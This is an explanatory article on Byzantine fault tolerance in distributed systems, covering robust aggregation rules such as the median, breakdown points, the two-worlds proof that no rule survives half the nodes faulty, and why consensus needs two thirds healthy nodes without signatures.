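# Why Byzantine-tolerant aggregation needs a healthy majority, and what happens without one

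## What is a Byzantine fault, and what is an aggregation rule supposed to do about it?

Byzantine fault tolerance is the ability of a distributed system (a group of computers that exchange messages and work on one task) to keep giving correct results while some of the computers misbehave in arbitrary ways. The problem came up in the late 1970s, in the design of flight-control computers. Today blockchains, replicated databases and systems that train machine-learning models across many machines use some form of this tolerance. Nearly all the methods need more than half of the computers to work properly, and some need more than two thirds.

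A service that runs on one machine is only as dependable as that machine, so designers use several. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) wrote that they knew of only one way to build a reliable computer system without relying on circuits that never fail. Several processors compute the same result, and the system takes a majority vote on their outputs.

A *node* is one participant in the system, such as a server, a sensor, a machine that does a share of a training run, or a model that casts a vote. A *healthy* node follows its instructions; the literature also calls such nodes honest, loyal, correct or non-faulty. A node is *faulty* once its behaviour departs from its specification, whatever the cause (Schneider, 1990, *Replication Management using the State Machine Approach*). The number of nodes is *n*, and *f* is the largest number of faulty nodes that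 the designers want the system to survive. An *aggregation rule*, such as a mean, a median or a vote, is the function that turns the nodes' reports into one result.

### How a node can fail

An outside observer sees only a node's messages, so it makes sense to classify failures by what happens to those messages. A node that crashes sends correct reports up to some moment and nothing after that. In an omission failure, some messages arrive and others don't, and the observer often can't tell whether the node failed to send the missing ones or the network lost them. Even a crash can look like message loss for a while, as Blanton (2026) warns in the lecture notes *Failure and Failure Detection*. In both kinds of failure, every report that does arrive is true.

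A node with a *Byzantine fault* may send anything: nothing, noise, yesterday's reading, or a false value close enough to the others to pass for a true one. Several faulty nodes can also coordinate their reports. In *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection*, Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel include messages meant to subvert the system in their description of Byzantine faults, and they count censorship and data corruption among the attacks it covers.

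*The Consensus Problem in Fault-Tolerant Computing* (Barborak, Malek and Dahbura, 1993) shows these classes as nested rings, with crashes at the center, followed by omissions, timing faults (a correct message at the wrong time), incorrect computation and finally Byzantine faults, which include all the others. So a system that survives f Byzantine faults also survives f crashes, but it needs more resources than one built to survive only crashes.

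Blanton's notes use "Byzantine" more narrowly, only for a node that shows different faults to different observers, for example by telling one neighbour "yes" and another "no". Work on aggregation mostly uses the wider sense, which also includes a sensor that sends the same wrong number to everybody.

Byzantine faults don't require malice. In 1990 Schneider could cite only anecdotal evidence that they occur in practice. He thought it prudent for life-critical systems to tolerate them, but that most other applications could assume "fail-stop" behaviour, in which a broken component halts and lets the others detect the failure. The evidence is better now. *TrainSDC* (2026) examines silent data corruption in large language model training, in which a hardware fault produces a wrong result without triggering an exception or error signal. The corruption may later cause a jump in the training loss,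 or it may leave a worse model without ever being noticed. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) traces such errors to causes like latent defects in the silicon, ageing circuits and aggressive voltage settings, which can create "unhealthy nodes" that malfunction constantly or only under heavy load.

Designers tend to assume that faulty nodes know the complete state of the system and work together against it, even though a fault may be as accidental as an ageing chip. Barborak and colleagues call this the safest and most conservative assumption, but also one that takes a lot of resources to defend against. It spares designers from having to predict how a chip will fail, because a guarantee that holds against every possible message also holds against whatever a broken chip sends.

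### The generals

The term "Byzantine fault" comes from a story in which several divisions of the Byzantine army surround an enemy city. Each division has its own general, and the generals can communicate only by messenger. They must agree on whether to attack or retreat, but some of them are traitors, who "may do anything they wish". Lamport later explained that he wanted a story because the image of philosophers seated around a table had drawn more attention to the "dining philosophers", another puzzle about computers that share resources, than he thought it deserved. He first made the generals Albanian, assuming that Albania was so closed that no Albanian would be around to object, but changed them after his colleague Jack Goldberg pointed out that Albanians also live elsewhere.

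The 1982 paper splits the generals' task in two. All loyal generals must reach the same decision, and a small number of traitors must not be able to push them into a bad one. To reach the same decision, every general needs the same list of reports and the same method of combining them. Getting the same list to everyone is hard when a traitor can send different messages to different people, and the two-thirds requirement comes from this difficulty. To keep a few traitors from causing a bad decision, the method of combining reports must be robust. An aggregation rule handles this second part, which is the only part left when a single trusted server collects one report from each node.

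Lamport and colleagues admitted that a "bad decision" is hard to define precisely, and they did not try. But they observed that a few traitors can swing a majority vote only if the loyal generals were almost evenly divided, and in that case neither plan was a bad one. The median of a set of numbers has a very similar property.

### Five sensors

Suppose five sensors measure the temperature of one room and report 10.0, 10.1, 9.9, 50 and 50. The last two are faulty. The mean is 26, which is wrong by 16 degrees. The median is 10.1, the third value when the reports are sorted (9.9, 10.0, 10.1, 50, 50).

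Here is what happens to both rules as the two faulty sensors change their reports and the three healthy ones stay as they are.

| The two faulty sensors report | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 26 | 10.1 |
| 50 and 1,000,000 | 200,016 | 10.1 |
| −1,000 and −1,000 | −394 | 9.9 |
| 50 and −1,000 | −184 | 10.0 |
| 10.4 and 10.4 | 10.16 | 10.1 |

A single faulty sensor can set the mean to any value. Suppose there are five sensors, and the four healthy ones send reports that add up to 40. The fifth can make the mean equal any number U by reporting 5U − 40, which is 4,960 for a mean of 1,000 and −40 for a mean of zero. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) extends this calculation to vectors and to any weighted sum in which every node has a non-zero weight, so choosing different non-zero weights doesn't help. A faulty node needs the other reports to hit U exactly, but it can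 do damage without them by sending any sufficiently large number.

The median, by contrast, never leaves the interval from 9.9 to 10.1. Suppose n is at least 2f + 1 and at most f nodes are faulty. Then at least f + 1 reports are at or above the median. If the median were above every healthy report, those f + 1 reports would all come from faulty nodes, but there are at most f. The same argument shows that the median can't be below every healthy report. *AutoPilot* (Chen, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) relies on this fact in a system that tunes the settings of a blockchain-style protocol while it runs. Each machine reports how well the current settings perform, and the system learns from the median because a faulty machine may report any figure. Under attacks with false measurements, the system with its full coordination scheme, of which the median is one part, outperformed a version without the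 scheme by 27.6% to 281.8%.

Statisticians express the difference as a *breakdown point*, the smallest share of faulty inputs at which a rule loses its guarantee. It is one half for the median but zero for the mean, which loses its guarantee with a single bad report, however many good ones there are.

The guarantee only keeps the median within the range of the healthy reports, and the faulty sensors can still move it inside that range. In the table, they can move it anywhere from 9.9 to 10.1, which matters little when the healthy sensors agree to a tenth of a degree. If the healthy sensors had read 5, 10 and 15, the same guarantee would be much less useful, because the faulty sensors could move the median anywhere from 5 to 15. A faulty report also need not look like an outlier. In the last row of the table, two reports of 10.4 move the median exactly as far as two reports of 50 do.

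Robust aggregation also loses some precision when nothing is wrong. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reports that, for a large group of monitors whose errors follow a normal distribution, the variance of the median is π/2 times that of the mean. It takes about 157 monitors with a median to match the precision of 100 with a mean.

### A good result is not a diagnosis

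A robust rule can work without identifying the faulty nodes. The median, for example, returns 10.1 but doesn't indicate which sensors are faulty.

The *trimmed mean* shows this more clearly because it does discard reports. It deletes the f largest and f smallest reports and averages the rest. With f = 2 and the five sensors above, it deletes both reports of 50, along with 9.9 and 10.0, and the result is again 10.1. Half of the deleted reports came from good sensors, so deletion doesn't show that a sensor is broken. Inspecting these five numbers also wouldn't reveal a broken sensor stuck at 10.0, but that sensor wouldn't harm the result.

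Engineers call the first task masking and the second diagnosis. Barborak and colleagues describe them as two research traditions that developed almost entirely separately, although both aim at a system that gives correct outputs despite faults. In masking, which is simpler, n processors do the same job and the system takes the majority result, which is correct despite up to f wrong results as long as n is at least 2f + 1. However, n machines then do the work of one. Diagnosis is meant to recover that capacity, because operators who know which processors are healthy can give each of them a different job.

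But diagnosis needs its own evidence. In the classic scheme, which Preparata, Metze and Chien published in 1967, processors test one another, and a central arbiter uses the results to work out which ones are faulty. A faulty tester may return any verdict, so a failed test doesn't prove that the tested processor is faulty. This scheme also needs at least 2f + 1 processors. Even a correct diagnosis can soon be out of date, because a processor can break just after passing its test, and its wrong outputs are then accepted as correct until the next round of tests.

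*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* notes that the mean would be safe if the server could set the weight of each faulty node to zero, but that someone would first have to find out which nodes are faulty. The median is useful because it doesn't require that knowledge.

### Where f comes from

The number f is an assumption that the designers make before the system runs. In Schneider's terms, a system is "t fault-tolerant" (his t is the f used here) if it meets its specification provided that no more than t components become faulty during some interval of interest. Designers typically choose the number from statistics on how often the components fail. If more than f components fail, the system might still work, but it isn't guaranteed to. Schneider saw an advantage in describing fault tolerance this way, because it makes the assumption explicit, while an average time between failures hides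 it.

A wrong choice of f hurts in both directions. Take the trimmed mean again and suppose the designers expected only one faulty sensor. The rule now deletes one report from each end, 9.9 and a single 50, and averages 10.0, 10.1 and 50. The result is 23.4, hardly better than the plain mean. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, proved that an underestimate can make the error arbitrarily large. (Federated learning trains one model on data that stays on many separate devices, and whoever runs it usually has no idea how many of the devices are faulty.)

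Overestimating the number of faulty nodes is safer than underestimating it, but it raises the lower bound on the worst-case error. Let *a* be the number of nodes that are actually faulty. Chen, Zhang and Huang measure the worst-case squared error of a rule relative to the spread of the healthy reports, and they show that this ratio can't fall below f/(n − a − f) for any rule that guarantees protection against f faults. With 100 nodes, all healthy, the lower bound is 0.11 for f = 10 and 0.67, six times as high, for f = 40.

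The median has no setting for f. In effect, f is always the largest whole number below half of n, and the median's guarantee still depends on the actual number of faults not exceeding it. If a third sensor sticks at 50, the reports become 9.9, 10.0, 50, 50 and 50, and the median is 50.

Replacing the median with a better formula would not solve the problem of three bad sensors in five. The mean breaks at one faulty node and the median holds out until half are faulty, but beyond that point the problem is intractable whatever rule the server uses. Chen, Zhang and Huang cite an earlier proof of this and restrict their whole analysis to fewer than half faulty. The limit comes from the task itself, which leaves the question of why it lies at half.

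## Why can no rule tell failed nodes from healthy ones once half have failed?

Suppose four sensors in one room report 10, 10, 20 and 20 degrees, and the designers want the system to tolerate two faulty sensors, so n = 4 and f = 2. Two different situations could have produced these readings.

- In world A the room is at 10 degrees. Sensors 1 and 2 are healthy and report 10, while sensors 3 and 4 are faulty and both report 20.
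- In world B the room is at 20 degrees. Sensors 3 and 4 are healthy and report 20, while sensors 1 and 2 are faulty and both report 10.

Both worlds fit the designers' assumption, because each has exactly two faulty sensors. In both, the server receives the same four numbers from the same four sensors. An aggregation rule's result depends only on these reports, so it is the same in both worlds, and it can't be close to both 10 and 20. If the designers accept an error of one degree, any acceptable result in world A is at most 11, which is at least 9 degrees too low in world B.

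This is a *two-worlds argument*, a proof that a task is impossible because two situations produce identical observations but require different answers. Here is how a few simple rules perform.

| Rule | Result | World A (truth 10) | World B (truth 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 15 | off by 5 | off by 5 |
| Median (average of the two middle values) | 15 | off by 5 | off by 5 |
| Smaller of the two middle values | 10 | correct | off by 10 |
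| Whatever sensor 4 reports | 20 | off by 10 | correct |

A more complex rule has the same problem. Even a neural network with a billion parameters would return some number for the input 10, 10, 20, 20, and that number would be wrong in at least one of the two worlds.

### Why the limit is exactly half

The construction needs two groups of nodes with no member in common, and each group must be large enough to be the complete set of healthy nodes. If at most f nodes are faulty, at least n − f are healthy. So each group needs n − f members, and the two together need 2(n − f). They fit among n nodes exactly when f is at least n/2. (Any nodes left over are faulty in both worlds and can report whatever they like.)

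With five sensors and f = 2, each world has at least three healthy sensors, and any two groups of three among the five share at least one. The shared sensor is healthy in both worlds, so it would report 10 in one and 20 in the other. The server would then receive different reports in the two worlds, which is enough to tell them apart.

That last step relies on all healthy sensors reporting the same value. When healthy nodes can legitimately report different values, a shared node only roughly determines the true value. This is one reason training can fail well before half of the workers are faulty.

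### Tossing a coin

A rule can also choose at random. Given the reports 10, 10, 20 and 20, it could return 10 with probability p and 20 otherwise. It would then be right with probability p in world A and 1 − p in world B.

A randomised rule produces the same distribution of results in both worlds, because the reports are the same. No single result is within one degree of both truths, so the rule's chances of being right in world A and in world B add up to at most one. In at least one of the worlds, the rule is therefore right at most half the time, which is no better than choosing between the two answers with a fair coin.

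Randomness doesn't help here, because the faulty sensors' reports work equally well whichever way the coin lands. It often helps against an adversary who must predict what the system will do, but this attack needs no prediction. A server that tossed a new coin every minute would be right about half the time, and its answers would again average about 15.

The odds of identifying the healthy sensors fall as the number of possible faults grows. Suppose six sensors report 10, 10, 20, 20, 30 and 30, and up to four of them may be faulty. Any of the three pairs could be the healthy one. A rule's chances of being right in these three cases add up to at most one, so in at least one case it is right at most a third of the time.

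### When the faulty nodes outnumber the healthy ones

When exactly half the nodes are faulty, they can only force a tie, but a faulty majority can determine the result. If three of five sensors are faulty, the true value is 10, and the reports are 10, 10, 20, 20 and 20, the median and the majority vote both return 20, the value the faulty sensors reported. Operators can't tell from the three-to-two split that the result is wrong, because they would see the same split when only two sensors are faulty and the result is correct.

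Designers who suspect that most of their sensors have failed cannot solve the problem by returning the value of the smaller group. That rule correctly gives 10 for these five reports, but the same reports would arrive if the truth were 20 and only the two sensors reporting 10 were faulty. In that case the rule would still return 10, whereas the median would correctly return 20.

Knowing that exactly three sensors are faulty wouldn't help, because a faulty sensor can report the truth. Suppose the room is at 10 degrees, two of the three faulty sensors report 10 along with the healthy pair, and the third reports 20. The reports are now 10, 10, 10, 10 and 20, and the only sensor in the smaller group is faulty. The original reports are still ambiguous too, since the healthy pair could be the two sensors reporting 10 or any two of the three reporting 20.

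### The groups are visible, but the label is missing

In all these examples, the groups are easy to see. A clustering program could separate the 10s from the 20s perfectly, but the operators still wouldn't know the temperature of the room, since they wouldn't know which group is healthy. Better outlier detection can't identify the healthy group, because an outlier is only a value far from the others, and each group is equally far from the other.

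The operators can't reliably identify the faulty pair by asking the sensors for more information. Suppose the sensors test one another, as in the diagnosis scheme of Preparata, Metze and Chien. Sensors 1 and 2 pass each other and fail sensors 3 and 4, while sensors 3 and 4 pass each other and fail sensors 1 and 2. These results fit world A and world B equally well, which is why that scheme also needs 2f + 1 processors. Error logs, humidity readings or written explanations from the sensors have the same problem, because in each world the faulty pair can send exactly what it would send if it were healthy and the other value were true.

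### Two formal versions

Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021), in *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization*, proved the limit for a much wider class of problems than averaging temperatures. Each node (they write "agent") has a *cost function*, which gives the cost of every possible decision x, and the server looks for the x with the lowest total cost. In their simplest example, several people or robots want to meet, x is the meeting place, and each one's cost is the cost of travelling there. Training a model has the same form, where x is the model's parameters and each worker's cost is the model's error on that worker's data.

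Faulty nodes may send false cost functions, so minimizing the total cost over all nodes is not a useful goal. The paper instead calls an algorithm *(f, ε)-resilient* if, despite up to f of the n nodes being faulty, for every set of n − f healthy nodes its output is within ε of a best decision for that set. The definition covers every such set because the server generally can't tell whether f nodes are faulty or fewer. Lemma 1 states that if f ≥ n/2, no deterministic algorithm is (f, ε)-resilient for any ε ≥ 0.

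The proof uses two nodes, one of which may be faulty. Let node 1's cost be lowest at x₁. Node 2 presents the same cost function shifted by 2ε + δ, for any δ > 0, so its cost is lowest at x₂ = x₁ + 2ε + δ. The output must be within ε of the healthy node's lowest point, but x₁ and x₂ are more than 2ε apart, so no output can be within ε of both. A deterministic algorithm gives the same output whichever node is healthy, so it must fail in at least one of the two cases.

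Suppose node 1 reports a home at kilometre 10 of a straight road, node 2 reports one at kilometre 12.5, and ε is 1 kilometre. The acceptable meeting places are kilometres 9 to 11 if node 1 is the healthy one, and 11.5 to 13.5 if node 2 is. A larger ε doesn't help, because a faulty node can report a more distant location. If ε were 100 kilometres, node 2 could report a home at kilometre 210.5.

The proof also covers algorithms that query the nodes over many rounds, because node 2 behaves throughout as a healthy node with a different cost function would, so its answers stay consistent. The lemma covers only deterministic algorithms, but the coin-tossing argument extends most of the result to randomised ones by showing that none can be right more than half the time in both cases.

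Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, deal with randomness directly. They study a form of federated learning in which each user has a *preferred model*, the one that answers questions as that user would. Honest users label data according to their preferred models, and the system combines everything into one global model. Attackers in this version can only submit misleading data, not arbitrary messages.

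The paper's corollary states that no algorithm can achieve even a weak guarantee when F, the number of faulty users, is at least N/2, half of the total. The guarantee requires the global model to be near the average of the honest users' preferred models. Its squared distance from that average may be as large as C² times the largest squared disagreement between two honest users, plus a small margin ε, where C can be any constant. The guarantee may also fail with some small probability δ, and the honest users may supply as much data as the algorithm needs.

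The proof uses a model with a single parameter. Half of the users prefer the value −1 and the other half prefer +1 (if N is odd, the one left over prefers 0). Every user submits data that faithfully reflects their preference. If the honest users are all in the first half, the disagreement that C multiplies is zero. With ε = 1/4, the global model must then lie within 1/2 of −1. If the honest users are all in the second half, it must lie within 1/2 of +1. The proof sets δ = 1/3, so each of these must happen with probability at least 2/3. No number is within 1/2 of both −1 and +1, so the two probabilities can't add up to more than 1, but they would have to add up to at least 4/3.

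Extra data doesn't help, because it only clarifies each group's preference, which was already clear. Farhadkhani and colleagues add that in applications without a clear ground truth, such as content moderation, a strategic user can hand over the entire dataset, prove that every calculation on it was correct, and still maintain that the data is honest. Discarding that data as an outlier might silence a real minority. So whether the data is honest sometimes depends on the user's intentions, which no inspection of the data can settle.

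### One half in statistics

Statisticians arrived at the same fraction through the breakdown point. In Donoho and Huber's (1983) version for finite samples, a rule breaks down when replacing k of the n observations can move the estimate arbitrarily far from its original value.

Hampel (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, recalls that he introduced the idea in his 1968 thesis to accompany another tool, which describes how an estimate reacts to very small errors. He needed to know how far from the ideal case that description would still be useful, and the simplest answer he could think of was the distance to the nearest point where the estimate becomes infinite.

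The definition allows breakdown points above one half. A rule that returns 15 whatever the sensors report has a breakdown point of 1, since replacing reports cannot change its result. Oja (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, calls such a rule "stupid", but the definition permits it. As Davies and Gather (2005) emphasise in *Breakdown and groups*, the limit of one half applies only if the rule is also *translation equivariant*, which means that adding the same number c to every report adds c to the result. The mean, the median and the trimmed mean all have this property. For example, converting the reports from Celsius to kelvin adds 273.15 to each report and therefore to the result.

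Oja gives a one-line proof that corrupting half the data can break any such rule. For example, suppose four sensors all report 10. Adding 1,000 to the first two reports gives 1,010, 1,010, 10 and 10. Subtracting 1,000 from the last two instead gives 10, 10, −990 and −990. The first list is the second with 1,000 added to every entry, so the rule's results for the two lists differ by exactly 1,000. At least one of them must therefore be 500 or more away from the original result. Larger shifts can move the result arbitrarily far.

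Davies and Gather prove a general ceiling of (n + 1)/2, rounded down, divided by n. This is two sensors out of four or three out of five, the smallest counts that satisfy f ≥ n/2. The median reaches this ceiling and fails abruptly there. In an example from *Rejoinder to "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, a player alters a sample one point at a time to push the median up to 100. The median stays near zero for nine moves and jumps to about 100 on the tenth.

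The statistical limit and the two-worlds argument are closely related but rule out slightly different things. The statistical limit concerns breakdown, which means unbounded error. Davies and Gather point out that a rule can reach a breakdown point of 1 if the range of possible values is known. If the room is known to be between −10 and 40 degrees, a rule can limit its result to that range, and its error will never exceed 50 degrees. But the reports 10, 10, 20 and 20 all lie inside the range, so the operators still can't tell whether the room is at 10 or 20.

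Work on distributed learning sometimes states the limit of 1/2 on the breakdown point without the condition of equivariance. In *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*, Liu, Huang and colleagues write that a small clean dataset is necessary once half of the workers may be faulty, because the breakdown point can't exceed 1/2, citing Hampel's 1971 paper. But Hampel stresses that his definition contains nothing about equivariance, so the definition alone doesn't yield the limit. Some kind of outside information is still needed, but the two-worlds argument is a better reason for it, because it applies to every rule, equivariant or not.

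### What the proof takes for granted

The two-worlds argument depends on four assumptions: the server has no trusted reference, more than one truth is possible, the guarantee must hold in the worst case, and faulty nodes can imitate healthy ones. If any of these is false, the proof fails, but that alone doesn't provide a rule that works.

A *trusted reference* is information that doesn't come from the suspect nodes. It can be much less precise than the sensors' reports. For example, a thermometer accurate to within 4 degrees would still show whether the room is at 10 or 20. There are also several other ways to tell which nodes are healthy.

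The possible true values must also be far enough apart that no single answer is acceptable for all of them. If the heating system guarantees a temperature between 18 and 20 degrees and an error of one degree is acceptable, the server can ignore the sensors and return 19, which will be close enough even if all four are faulty. This is the constant rule again, and it is sensible when the sensors would add little to what the designers already know.

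Everyday experience contradicts the worst-case requirement more often than the others, because people follow majorities all the time and usually do well. Suppose the true temperature is equally likely to be 10 or 20 degrees, each of five sensors fails independently with a probability of 10%, and every failed sensor reports the other value. When the reports split three to two, two failures are nine times as likely as three, so the larger group is right 90% of the time. Following the larger group still gives the wrong answer whenever three sensors have failed, so it works well on average but guarantees nothing. Its accuracy also depends on the failure rate, which the reports don't include. If the failure rate were 60%, the larger group would be right only 40% of the time, and the server would do better to follow the smaller one.

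### Faults that don't agree with each other

Liu (2021) notes in *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* that most research on fault-tolerant optimisation makes no assumption about how faulty nodes behave. This makes the two-worlds argument possible, because faulty nodes can then send exactly the reports that healthy nodes would have sent in another world.

Whether any translation-equivariant rule can survive depends on the exact values in the sample. Davies and Gather compare two samples of six numbers. The first consists of 1.5, 1.8 and 1.3, plus the same three values shifted up by a large amount λ. As λ grows, every translation-equivariant rule breaks down on this sample. The second sample is the same except that it contains 1.51 + λ instead of 1.5 + λ. An equivariant rule that survives on this sample is easy to define, because the extra hundredth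 distinguishes the two groups.

This is more a loophole in the proof than a practical defence, because faulty nodes that know the rule would copy exactly. Hampel also guessed that such a rule would have a breakdown point of only 0.005 if tiny shifts in many readings count as well as gross errors in a few. Moving 1.5 up by 0.005 and its copy down by 0.005 makes the groups match again.

If the faulty nodes can't coordinate at all, however, the server can sometimes identify the right answer even when most nodes have failed. Suppose ten nodes perform the same calculation, whose answer is a 64-bit number, so there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible answers. Seven of the nodes are broken and return unrelated random numbers, and the other three return the same number. The chance that some three of the seven random numbers match is 35 divided by 2¹²⁸, or about one in 10³⁷, so the server can trust the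 answer that three nodes share.

Finding the correct answer does require a rule that looks for agreement, which the median doesn't do. If the correct answer is a small number such as 10, nearly all the random values lie above it, and the median of the ten reports is some enormous, unrelated number. A rule that returns the most frequent value gets the right answer. Davies and Gather describe a similar case with continuous data, where a small part of the data lies very close to a straight line and the rest is noise. It may well be possible to find the line even if 99% of the data is noise.

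So the limit of one half applies to faults that can agree with each other. In the example with ten nodes, the size of the largest group of faulty nodes with the same answer matters more than the total number of faults. If three of the seven faulty nodes report the same wrong number, the server receives two groups of three matching answers and, as with the four sensors, has no way to tell which is correct. If four do, the most common answer is wrong.

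Broken nodes can also agree without colluding when there are few possible answers. If a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes replaces the 64-bit calculation, and the seven broken nodes answer at random, at least five of them will vote "no" about 23% of the time, which is enough to tie or win. If they always give a wrong answer instead, all seven will vote "no", because that is the only wrong answer.

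## Why do some systems need two thirds of the nodes healthy, some a half and some only one?

Published thresholds for fault tolerance seem to contradict each other. Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved that more than two thirds of the nodes must be healthy, but they also showed that a system with digital signatures can survive any number of faulty nodes (Lindell, Lysyanskaya and Rabin, *On the Composition of Authenticated Byzantine Agreement*). Dolev and Strong's 1983 theorem also allows any number of faults, as long as at least one node is healthy (Decentralized Thoughts blog, 2019). Yet many blockchains become insecure once an attacker controls more than half of the nodes.

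These results are all correct but make different assumptions about what the nodes must agree on, whether they can sign messages, how late a message can arrive, and who reads the output.

### What the nodes must agree on

In a *consensus* protocol, nodes exchange messages until each healthy node decides on a value. Civit, Gilbert and colleagues (2023), in *All Byzantine Agreement Problems are Expensive*, define the task by three conditions:

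- Termination: every healthy node eventually decides.
- Agreement: no two healthy nodes decide on different values.
- Validity: the decision must fit the nodes' inputs in some specified way.

Without validity, the nodes could satisfy the other two conditions by always deciding "0" without exchanging any messages. Validity has several versions, and each defines a different problem.

In *broadcast*, one node is the sender, and every node knows which one it is. If the sender is healthy, all healthy nodes must decide on its value. If the sender is faulty, they can decide on any value, as long as they all decide on the same one.

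In *input agreement*, which researchers usually call Byzantine agreement or strong consensus, every node starts with its own value. If all healthy nodes start with the same value, they must decide on it. Five sensors agreeing on one temperature are an example, whereas a control room sending an order to four machines is a case of broadcast.

### Three nodes without signatures

Suppose a sender S broadcasts to A and B, and one of the three may be faulty. A receives 1 from S, but B tells A that S sent 0. If B is faulty, A must decide 1, because S is healthy. But S may instead be faulty and have sent 1 to A and 0 to B. A can't distinguish these cases, so it decides 1 in both. In the second case, B has received 0 from S and heard from A that S sent 1, so by the same reasoning it decides 0, and the two healthy nodes disagree.

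Fischer, Lynch and Merritt (1986) proved in *Easy impossibility proofs for distributed consensus problems* that no protocol can settle the matter by exchanging more messages. A later post on Decentralized Thoughts gives a version of their proof for input agreement among three nodes.

Take any protocol for three nodes and make two copies of each node's program. A, B and C start with 1, while A′, B′ and C′ start with 0. Connect the six programs in a ring, in the order A, B, C, A′, B′, C′. Each program has one neighbour of each of the other two types, as in a normal system of three. For example, A exchanges messages with B and C′, and those messages contain nothing that distinguishes the ring from a normal system.

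Any two neighbours in the ring could be the healthy nodes of a real three-node system, with the faulty third node running the other four programs. Here are three such systems.

| Healthy nodes | Programs the faulty node runs | What the protocol must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| A and B, both starting with 1 | C, A′, B′, C′ | Both decide 1 (validity) |
| B′ and C′, both starting with 0 | A, B, C, A′ | Both decide 0 (validity) |
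| A, starting with 1, and C′, starting with 0 | B, C, A′, B′ | Both decide the same value (agreement) |

All six programs run in the same ring whether B or C is the faulty node, so A receives the same messages and must decide 1 in both cases. Likewise, C′ decides 0 whether A or B is faulty. But when B is faulty, A and C′ are the two healthy nodes, and they decide on different values. So no protocol can meet all the requirements.

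In the first row of the table, C makes each healthy node look faulty to the other. It behaves towards A as if it had been talking to a B with input 0, and towards B as if it had been talking to an A with input 0. In the post's informal summary, A can't decide whom to trust if B and C accuse each other without proof. Randomised protocols face the same limit, even if their designers accept a small constant probability of error.

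The result extends to larger systems. If n is at most 3f, the nodes can be split into three groups of at most f each. Three computers could then each run all the programs of one group, which would turn a protocol for, say, six nodes and two faults into one for three nodes and one fault. That three-node protocol can't exist, so the six-node protocol can't either. Surviving one fault therefore takes at least four nodes, and surviving two takes at least seven.

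This limit is stricter than the one for sensors that report to a trusted server. Five sensors with a server can tolerate two faults, but five nodes that must reach the same decision by themselves, without signatures, can tolerate only one, because a faulty node can send different messages to different nodes. Civit and colleagues show that changing the validity condition hardly helps. Without signatures, when n is at most 3f, nodes can solve only trivial problems, in which some fixed answer is always acceptable.

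### What signatures change

A digital signature is data that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, and that anyone with the matching public key can check. If every node knows all the public keys in advance, the ring construction fails because the faulty node C doesn't have B's secret key. C therefore can't frame B by running a copy of B that signs messages B never sent.

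(Signatures aren't the only way to block the construction. The faulty node has to run four programs at once, or n + f in general. In Bitcoin and similar systems, nodes must do costly computation to take part, so an attacker with limited computing power can't imitate that many. Such systems can tolerate nearly half of the computing power being faulty without anyone distributing keys beforehand.)

In the example with sender S, node B must now back its claim that S sent 0 by showing a 0 signed by S. If B has one and A has a 1 signed by S, the two messages together prove that S is faulty. A and B can then both decide on a default value, such as "no order". Timing is still a problem, because an accomplice of S might show A the second value too late for A to pass it on.

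Dolev and Strong's *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement* (1982) handles late messages by requiring more signatures the later a value arrives. Roughgarden's *Foundations of Blockchains* (2021) assumes that every message arrives within one time step and presents the protocol as follows.

1. At step 0, the sender signs its value and sends it to everyone.
2. At each step t from 1 to f + 1, a node accepts a new value if the message carries the signatures of the sender and at least t − 1 other nodes. It then adds its own signature and sends the message to everyone else.
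3. At the end, a node that has accepted exactly one value decides on it. A node that has accepted none, or more than one, decides on the default.

Suppose A and B are healthy, while the sender S and a fourth node D are faulty. Here f = 2, so the protocol runs until step 3. S sends a signed 1 to A and B, which accept it at step 1. S also sends D a signed 0, and D tries to get A to accept it without it reaching B.

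If D's message reaches A in time for step 2, it needs two signatures, and D can supply its own and S's. A accepts the 0, signs it and sends it to B, who receives it with three signatures in time for step 3 and accepts it too. Both have now accepted two values, so both decide on the default. If D delays the message until step 3, A requires three signatures, but the two faulty nodes can produce only two, so A rejects the message and D again fails to make A and B disagree.

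The same reasoning works for any number f of faulty nodes. A value accepted at the last step carries f + 1 signatures, so at least one comes from a healthy node, which will already have sent the value to everyone. This argument doesn't require a healthy majority. If 98 of 100 nodes were faulty, the two healthy nodes would still agree, although the protocol would need 99 steps after the sender's first message.

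All of these steps are necessary. If the protocol in the example stopped after step 2, D could get the 0 to A just in time, and A would decide on the default while B decided 1. Dolev and Strong proved that, as long as at least two nodes are healthy, no protocol can guarantee broadcast in f or fewer rounds of messages, even if the only thing faulty nodes do is fail to pass messages on.

Their protocol also needed far fewer messages than earlier ones, whose message counts grew exponentially with the number of faults. A node never needs to pass on more than two values, because two different values signed by the sender prove that the sender is faulty. The total number of messages therefore grows only with the square of n.

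### A signature doesn't make a report true

If each node in turn acts as the sender of a broadcast, every healthy node ends up with the same list of everyone's inputs. This is called *interactive consistency*, and signatures make it possible with any number of faults. Four sensors could use it to agree that their signed reports were 10, 10, 20 and 20 degrees, but they still wouldn't know the actual temperature.

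This is why input agreement needs a healthy majority even with signatures. Civit and colleagues give a short proof for n = 2f, using the two-worlds argument with half of the nodes starting with 0 and the other half with 1. Signatures don't affect the proof because each faulty node signs its false input with its own key, so no signature is forged.

With a healthy majority, the nodes can decide on the most common value in the list. Momose and Ren (2020) note in *Optimal Communication Complexity of Authenticated Byzantine Agreement* that converting Dolev and Strong's broadcast into a protocol for input agreement lowers its tolerance from f < n to f < n/2, the best any such protocol can achieve.

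So signatures and messages that arrive on time let the generals give everyone the same list of reports, however many traitors there are, but they don't make the combined result more accurate.

Designers can also choose a different validity condition, such as *weak validity*, which requires the nodes to decide on their common input only if every node is healthy. With signatures, this is possible for any number of faults, but only because a single fault allows the nodes to decide on any value.

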